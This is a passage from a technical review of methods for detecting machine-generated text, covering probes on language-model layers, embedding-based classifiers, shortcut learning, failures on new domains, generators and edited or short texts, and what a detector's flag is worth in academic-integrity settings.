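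The paper compared three ways to find the directions. The first uses the weights of a logistic regression trained on the layer's vectors. The second subtracts the average human vector from the average machine vector. The third pairs human texts with machine texts, subtracts one vector from the other in each pair, and takes the first principal component of the differences. On a large test set from a 2025 competition, with Llama-2-7B as the reading model, their F1 scores were 0.837, 0.690 and 0.615, respectively. Logistic regression can give less weight to coordinates that vary widely within each group. The other two methods don't make this adjustment, and their worst results on new domains were often close to guessing.

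The third method is the basis of *RepreGuard*, an earlier detector by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025). The detector averages a text's projections onto the directions and compares the result with a threshold. With Llama-3.1-8B as the reading model, they report an average AUC of 93.5% on generators not in the training data, and about 90% after training on 16 pairs of texts.

These AUCs call for caution because Chen and colleagues evidently computed the Binoculars AUC from yes-or-no verdicts, so a badly placed threshold lowers it even when the ranking is good. In the same table, the Binoculars AUC changes with the training set, although training affects only the threshold, and a true AUC does not depend on a threshold.

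This may partly explain why Chen and colleagues report 91.6% for RepreGuard on new domains in DetectRL, while Quaremba and colleagues report an average of only 0.60. The latter's RepreGuard scores on familiar text are all multiples of 0.002, as they would be if they came from yes-or-no verdicts on 500 texts. Quaremba and colleagues also trained on one domain at a time instead of the three used in the original test, and training on fewer domains makes a misplaced threshold more likely.

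The choice of reading model can matter even more. With GPT-Neo-2.7B, RepreGuard did no better than guessing in its developers' own tests. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva used that model for their main comparison, so RepreGuard's failure there was predictable. They also added a comparison on the Llama model that suits RepreGuard. SV-Detect's lowest AUC on a new DetectRL domain was 0.818 with GPT-Neo and 0.940 with the smaller but newer Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

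SV-Detect transfers well between collections, but fine-tuned models sometimes do better. After training on 500 human texts and versions polished by GPT-3.5, it beat fine-tuned RoBERTa models on DetectRL and on PADBen, a collection of paraphrased texts. With training data from DetectRL instead, RoBERTa-large did slightly better on the other collections. On RAID, without any RAID training, the best version of SV-Detect caught 56.3% of machine texts at a 5% false positive rate. It had trouble mainly with text from models that had no chat training, since its training data contained no such text.

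To see what the directions represent, Vishnyakov and Gaintseva converted them into words with the reading model's output step. Across four reading models, the machine side produced "utilizing", "utilization" and "endeavors", and the human side tended towards words like "anyway" and "basically". A classifier that used only counts of similar features, such as dashes, formal connectives and casual hedges, reached AUCs of 0.88 to 0.91 on DetectRL, where the full detector exceeded 0.99. Much of the signal is therefore ordinary formality, but the inner layers also contain information that these counts miss.

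On one benchmark, the last three layers had most of the weight, but on DetectRL the weight was spread out, with peaks in the first three layers, around layers 14 to 18, and at layer 21. This is a reason to use all the layers rather than search for the best one.

### Intrinsic dimension as a single feature

*Intrinsic dimension* can also describe one text at a time. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (2023) treats the RoBERTa vectors of a text's tokens, about 300 of them, as a cloud of points. A program draws random subsets of n points and measures the length of the shortest network that connects them. This length grows roughly in proportion to n^κ, and the dimension is

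d = 1 / (1 − κ)

If the points lay along a line, adding more wouldn't lengthen the network, so κ would be 0 and d would be 1. On a flat sheet, κ would be ½ and d would be 2. Logistic regression then classifies the text from d alone.

The dimension of a text's embedding cloud is a single number that doesn't depend on where the cloud lies, so a change of subject should have little effect on detection. Kuznetsov and colleagues found that the method transferred well between domains for davinci-003 but failed completely with GPT-4o. Davinci-003's texts have a lower dimension than human ones, while GPT-4o's have a higher one, so a rule learned on davinci-003 ranks GPT-4o's texts and human texts in the wrong order. In tests by Quaremba and colleagues, the method's AUC was between 0.47 and 0.77 even on familiar text.

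The higher dimension of GPT-4o's texts doesn't contradict the narrower region that machine texts occupy in Llama, because dimension describes the tokens within a text and the region describes a collection of texts. But the GPT-4o result is a reason not to treat either measure as a permanent sign of machine writing.

### Keeping or removing the leading components

Quaremba and colleagues keep only the leading 100 principal components of an embedding and get excellent transfer. Kuznetsov and colleagues start from the opposite idea, that the leading components carry style and topic and a detector should discard them, but their own experiments favour keeping them. Removing the single largest component made little difference. Removing the top quarter damaged transfer in RoBERTa, BERT and Phi-2, while removing components with little variation did no harm. Their gains came from deleting coordinates,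 attention heads and concepts, which removes different directions from the embedding space.

The probes also don't depend on the reduction to 100 components, which mainly saves memory and computation. With all 4,096 dimensions, the layer-averaged probe did slightly better on the Wikipedia tasks, by 0.7 to 1.6 points. With only ten components, it did 5 to 12 points worse than with 100.

The two studies still differ in ways that affect what a leading component contains. One averaged the last layer's tokens, mostly in small encoders, while the other used the last token of every layer in a model some 70 times larger. The order of the components also depends on the training data. When half the training texts are machine-made and all come from one domain, authorship accounts for a large share of the variation and should appear early, but it may appear late when the subjects vary. In the earlier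 example with ten topic coordinates and one for origin, origin would be the eleventh and last component, so keeping only the first ten would discard it.

### What carries over to E5

None of these results comes from E5. The closest are from the experiments on BERT and on the much larger GTE models. Kuznetsov and colleagues used uncased BERT-base, the same model that E5-base starts from.

Human and machine texts separate along Llama's first two components, but clustering finds no such split in E5-v2's vectors. Keeping only the leading components is therefore probably riskier with E5 than with Llama, at least on texts about many subjects.

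A direct test would be to train a separate logistic regression on the averaged token vectors from each layer of E5-base, do the same for BERT, and test both sets of classifiers on a new domain. This would take little extra compute, since E5-base computes all 12 of its layers for every text anyway. If E5 matched BERT in the early layers and did worse only near the end, contrastive training would have weakened the signal mainly in the layers that detectors usually use. If E5 matched BERT at every layer, there would be little reason to use anything other than its final vector.

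## How detectors fail on new topics, new generators and real mixtures of text

A detector can score well on a test collection without recognising machine writing, because the human and machine texts often differ in other ways, such as topic, length or file formatting. Topic is a particular risk for classifiers that use E5 vectors, because it accounts for most of the distance between the vectors.

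### Learning the collection instead of the writer

In the earlier example, ten coordinates depend on topic and one on origin, and the best linear rule labels 97.7% of texts correctly when topics are balanced. Suppose instead that the machine texts in the training collection are more often about certain subjects, so that they average one standard deviation (0.2) higher than the human texts on every topic coordinate. The best linear rule for this collection also uses topic, which raises its accuracy on the collection to 99.5%. But it wrongly flags 28% of human texts about the subjects typical of the machine texts.

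Formatting can be an even easier shortcut for detectors. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined ten sets of scientific texts from public benchmarks. In two sets of arXiv abstracts, the human texts kept their source files' line breaks about every 76 characters, while a typical line of machine text was 480 characters long. Every human abstract in these sets contained a double space, compared with about 2% of machine abstracts.

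Whether a detector can use this formatting difference depends on its tokenizer. RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps line breaks and repeated spaces, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa had an F1 of at least 0.995 on the arXiv abstracts. On four collections without the formatting difference, it gave every text the same label, and its F1 averaged over the two labels was 0.333. That rose to 0.652 when Voznyuk and Grabovoy standardised the formatting of the training texts. BERT's tokenizer discards line breaks and repeated spaces, so E5-base and E5-large can't learn this shortcut, though they can still use curly quotes and dashes.

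Smaller traces can matter too. In one dataset examined in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), ChatGPT's texts tended to end in a full stop and human texts in a space. The wording of the prompt also affects the output. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) gave the same models the same Russian writing tasks in different wordings, which shifted the scores of all four detection methods, three in one direction and one in the other.

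### Tests for shortcuts

Matching topics means pairing each human text with a machine text on the same subject, for example one generated from the same headline. A detector trained on such pairs can still learn to tell them apart by length. When Rivera Soto and colleagues controlled only the topics of their training texts, their ProtoNet model learned to use length, which lowered its test score by 8.8%. The model did best when they also cut every text to at most 64 tokens. The Arabic detector built on multilingual E5 may have had the same problem, since its human training texts were twice as long as its machine ones.

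Another test is to train a classifier on only the suspected shortcut. A topic-only baseline could use just the titles, and its AUC should be 0.5 if the human and machine texts match in topic. Kirichenko's baseline used only the source of each text and separated human from machine perfectly, so a high score on that corpus isn't evidence that a detector recognises style. However, a baseline's success doesn't always mean the corpus is flawed. Voznyuk and Grabovoy's classifier used 27 surface features and no word identities, and its F1 was between 0.833 and 0.997 on all ten sets. On three of them, formatting was almost useless and the classifier relied largely on the longer words in the machine texts, which are a real difference in style.

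A third approach changes the shortcut without changing the words. Voznyuk and Grabovoy re-wrapped machine abstracts in the human style and, as a control, in the machine style. For a public detector trained on HC3, the human-style version reversed 42 to 58 percentage points more of the correct decisions than the control did. *Style as a Confound* (2026) applies similar reasoning to non-native academic writing from before ChatGPT, comparing each document with a professionally edited version. Since people wrote the originals and made the edits, a detector of machine origin should score both versions about equally.

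None of these replaces a test on domains and generators absent from the training data. Across the ten scientific sets, the surface classifier's score did not predict how badly detectors transferred to other sets. Some methods, such as the linear probes on Llama's inner layers, do well on such tests, while others do very badly. Baidya and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on one question-and-answer collection, and its AUC on another was only 0.634.

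### Features that change direction

Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, used simple linguistic features to see what detectors learn. They started with 38, such as sentence length and the share of pronouns, and selected the 30 most useful for each of two collections. One was the PAN 2025 data, and the other, from a 2025 competition at the COLING conference, had 610,767 English texts from at least a dozen domains. These are the ranges of F1 for four types of classifier:

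| Training data | Tested on PAN | Tested on COLING |
|---|---|---|
| PAN | 0.955–0.973 | 0.672–0.766 |
| COLING | 0.781–0.828 | 0.755–0.803 |

Most of the test texts are machine-made, so a program that flagged every text would score 0.78 on PAN and about 0.77 on the COLING texts in the paper's error analysis. Classifiers tested on a different collection from their training data did little or no better. Even when trained and tested on COLING, the best classifier wrongly flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts, or 74%.

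According to SHAP, the PAN classifier relied mainly on the variety of parts of speech, while the COLING classifier relied mainly on the number of paragraphs and how compressible the text was. The human texts that the COLING classifier correctly identified had a median of 17 paragraphs. Those it wrongly flagged as machine-written had a median of one, the same as the machine texts it correctly identified.

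Some features also have a higher average for human text in one collection but for machine text in another. The table gives the human average first and the machine average second. Ghostbuster is a third collection that the researchers used only for testing.

| Feature | PAN | COLING | Ghostbuster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct words as a share of all words | 0.555 / 0.590 | 0.626 / 0.608 | 0.494 / 0.494 |
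| Discourse markers per text | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.38 / 0.55 | 2.13 / 1.38 |
| Modal verbs as a share of all words | 0.015 / 0.009 | 0.012 / 0.014 | 0.012 / 0.011 |
| Reading ease | 64 / 43 | 78 / 72 | 82 / 70 |
| Variation in sentence length | 14.7 / 8.6 | 8.9 / 7.9 | 7.6 / 6.1 |

A classifier that learned from PAN that machine text has fewer discourse markers would be wrong about COLING. But the last two features differ in the same direction in both datasets, so machine text may still have some stable features. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) concludes that linguistic features generalise, but when both the domain and the generator were unfamiliar, the average F1 ranged from 0.433 to 0.811 depending on the domain.

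A measurement error may explain part of the failure. Pudasaini and colleagues define the variety of parts of speech as an entropy, and its average is about 2.3 on PAN and 12 on COLING. An entropy of 12 bits would need at least 4,096 grammatical tags, but English taggers use around 50. Pudasaini and colleagues probably computed the feature differently for the two collections, which would disrupt any classifier that depends on it.

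Their most encouraging result comes from Ghostbuster, where combining all four PAN classifiers gave an average F1 of 0.946. The classifier that had done best on PAN averaged only 0.640 there, so the best classifier on familiar text can be a poor choice for unfamiliar text.

### Confident errors on unfamiliar human text

Fine-tuned encoders have a similar weakness. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa on four benchmarks, adding only a single output layer. On text like its training data, it roughly matched or beat the specialised detectors published with those benchmarks.

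They then trained it on nine of the ten domains in MAGE and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for every domain. The average AUC was 0.934, compared with 0.982 when the training data included all ten domains. At a false positive rate of 1%, recall fell from 80.1% to 58.8%, and to 27.4% on the hardest domain, a set of news texts.

The detector's probabilities were much less reliable than its AUC suggests. Of 5,000 human texts from unfamiliar domains, 3,019 (60.4%) received a machine probability of at least 0.95. Nearly all the detector's predictions were either at least 0.95 or at most 0.05, and 31% of those were wrong, almost always because it had labelled a human text as machine-made. The AUC stayed high because machine texts usually scored even higher than human ones. Fitting a new threshold to human texts from the new domain could bring false positives back to 1%, but the detector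 would then miss about 41% of machine texts.

Changing the whole benchmark usually reduced performance more. A detector trained on academic texts from the FAID benchmark had an AUC of 0.551 on MAGE. One trained on another benchmark, MIRAGE, had an AUC of 0.920 on FAID but caught only 4.2% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate. The detector trained on MAGE, however, caught 89.6% on HC3. Shen and colleagues found that pooling several benchmarks narrowed the gap but did not close it. Adapting the detector with ten human and ten machine texts from each new MAGE domain raised average recall from 58.8% to 62.5%, and combining the adapted and original detectors raised it to 69.0%.

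Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026), in *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, found the same kind of failure on news articles. They trained RoBERTa on an extended version of HC3, and the model identified nearly all the machine-written articles but also flagged 43.4% of 1,199 human-written ones.

Detectors can also fail on new generators, which may write unlike the models in the training data. Pudasaini and colleagues' best PAN classifier missed 23% of texts by GPT-5.2 but under 1% of those by Gemini 3 Pro. Their best COLING classifier missed 3% of the GPT-5.2 texts and 18% of the Gemini 3 Pro texts. The test included no human texts, so a low miss rate is weak evidence that a classifier works if it also flags most human writing.

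### Human text edited by AI

Many real documents are partly human and partly machine-made, and researchers disagree on how to label them. Desai and colleagues count a person's text as AI prose if a language model has edited it, even though the lightest edits in one of their sources change a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only if the editing exceeds a threshold. In Desai and colleagues' sample, Claude Fable 5.2 identified AI prose in 96.5% of fully machine-made texts but in only 81.2% of those where the ideas were human.

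Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had Gemini 3 Flash polish 642 published abstracts and write new ones from the articles. The table shows the percentage that two commercial detectors flagged:

| Text | Pangram 3.2 | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Originals, 2013–2015 | 0 | 0 |
| The same abstracts, polished | 64.4 | 37.6 |
| New abstracts for the same articles | 97.4 | 84.3 |
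| Originals, 2023–2025 | 14.9 | 8.9 |
| The same abstracts, polished | 80.1 | 48.5 |

The flags on polished abstracts are correct if the detector is meant to find any wording a model has edited, but not if it is meant to find work the researcher didn't do. The prompt's instructions also went beyond correcting grammar to making the prose better and more human-sounding. Some researchers may have used AI for the recent originals, so the flags on those abstracts aren't confirmed errors either. Pangram flagged 2.1% of the recent originals in chemistry and 26.6% in theology.

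Detectors can also miss edited text. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed 26.5% of AI-rewritten ones in the social sciences and 45.2% in the health sciences. The miss rate depended strongly on which version of a language model did the rewriting. *C-HAT-Bench* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 detectors on Chinese documents. Their average AUC was 12% lower on mixtures and guided rewrites than on texts a model had continued from a short human opening. The AUC of one detector, BLOOMZ-3B, fell from 0.979 to 0.668 after light rewriting.

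AI editing may be hard to detect partly because it leaves less regular traces, as the title of *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) suggests. The paper does find some overused words, such as "notably", which is 27 times as common in AI-edited text as in human text. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, found that twelve detectors often flagged even minimally polished writing and had trouble telling light polishing from heavy.

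A single E5 vector is poorly suited to mixed texts because average pooling blends the human and machine parts. In the eleven-coordinate example with balanced topics, texts with a quarter of their tokens from a machine would average about 0.05 on the origin coordinate. This is below the threshold of 0.1, and the classifier would flag only 16% of such texts. It also couldn't use the vector to identify which passages were machine-made.

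Detection is even harder when someone alters the text to avoid it. When Karr and colleagues did this to the AI-written abstracts, the two detectors flagged at most 4% of them. The detectors were therefore more likely to flag an abstract whose author had openly used AI to polish it than an AI-written one that had been disguised.

### Short texts

Many detectors average a score over tokens, and an average over few tokens varies more. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derive what happens when someone sets a threshold on texts of n₀ tokens and uses it on texts of n tokens. If the average human score doesn't depend on length,

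false positive rate = 1 − Φ( z × √(n/n₀) )

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve below x, and z is 2.33 for an intended rate of 1%. A threshold set at 200 tokens then gives a rate of 12% at 50 tokens and 30% at 10.

A linear classifier on E5's averaged token vectors also averages a score over tokens, because applying its weights to the average vector gives the same result as scoring each token vector and averaging the scores. The effect would probably be smaller for E5, because subject and register affect all the tokens of a text together, and the variation they cause doesn't shrink as texts get longer.

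Detectors differ in how text length affects their false positive rate. Janga and Zhan set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200-token texts and applied them to 10-token texts. Binoculars then flagged 29.4% of human texts, while two simpler methods flagged under 2%, because short human texts scored lower on average. Separate thresholds for each length kept the rate at about 5%, but Binoculars caught only 10.5% of machine texts at 10 tokens, compared with 59.1% at 200. Janga and Zhan recommend giving no verdict at lengths where a detector catches too few machine texts.

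Length-specific thresholds worked better for a trained detector in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of Kazakh, where they cut false positives on 50-word texts from 26.9% to 1.5% while the detector still caught 79.4% of machine texts. Training at the right length also helps. Quaremba and colleagues trained their linear probes on 150-character arXiv texts and got AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99 on similar texts. Student essays are harder, at least for detectors not made for short text. In *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025), every detector got worse as the researchers cut essays from about 300 words to 50.

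### What a flag is worth

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which 5% (500) are machine-written, and the detector catches 95% of those. The value of a flag then depends on the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | Machine essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 475 | 95 | 83% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 43.4% | 475 | 4,123 | 10% |

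The last row uses the rate that Morloher and colleagues measured on unfamiliar news. A flag multiplies the odds of machine authorship by recall divided by the false positive rate. Here the odds start at 1 to 19, and at a 5% false positive rate a flag multiplies them by 19, which makes them even.

The public E5-small detector catches 93.9% of machine texts on the RAID benchmark at a 5% false positive rate. If both rates held for these essays, half its flags would be wrong. They may not hold, because the thresholds come from RAID's own kinds of text, and an essay's subject and length and the student's command of English may change the error rate. Running a second classifier on the same E5 vector adds little, since both would tend to make the same mistakes.

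An embedding-based score is therefore too weak to prove misconduct by itself. Pudasaini and colleagues recommend that institutions prohibit automatic punishment based on detector scores. Karr and colleagues suggest looking at drafts, revision histories and the writer's own explanation of the work.

### The case that detection is workable

Many of these failures may come from narrow training data and badly chosen thresholds. RoBERTa trained on narrow data wrongly flagged 43.4% of 1,199 human news articles. When Morloher and colleagues trained it on a more varied collection, it flagged only one, but it caught just 48% of the machine articles. Variety may not fully explain the drop in false positives, because DistilBERT, a smaller model, also flagged only one human article after training on the narrow data.

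A strict threshold makes each flag more trustworthy, but it also makes the detector miss more machine text. Desai and colleagues report that Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 English human texts and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. If a detector with a false positive rate of 0.02% caught only 60% of the 500 machine essays, it would flag 300 of them and about two human essays, so over 99% of its flags would be right. An E5-based detector could aim for the same standard, but its developers would have to show that it meets that standard on the kind of writing they mean to check. Showing with 95% confidence that its false positive rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 human texts with no false flags.

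Detectors are also more useful for estimating how common machine text is than for judging individuals, because known error rates can be corrected for:

machine share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In the 5% row above, the detector flags 9.5% of the essays, and half of those flags are wrong. The formula still gives the true share: (0.095 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 5%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* corrects its estimates using the false positives from its control period.

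However, the university can't use old human texts to check whether recall has changed. If newer generators had cut recall to 60% and the university still assumed 95%, it would estimate the machine share at 3.1% instead of 5%. Recall also varies by language. The open detector in the web study caught 36.3% of machine texts in languages other than English, while Pangram 4 caught 70.8% of the same texts.
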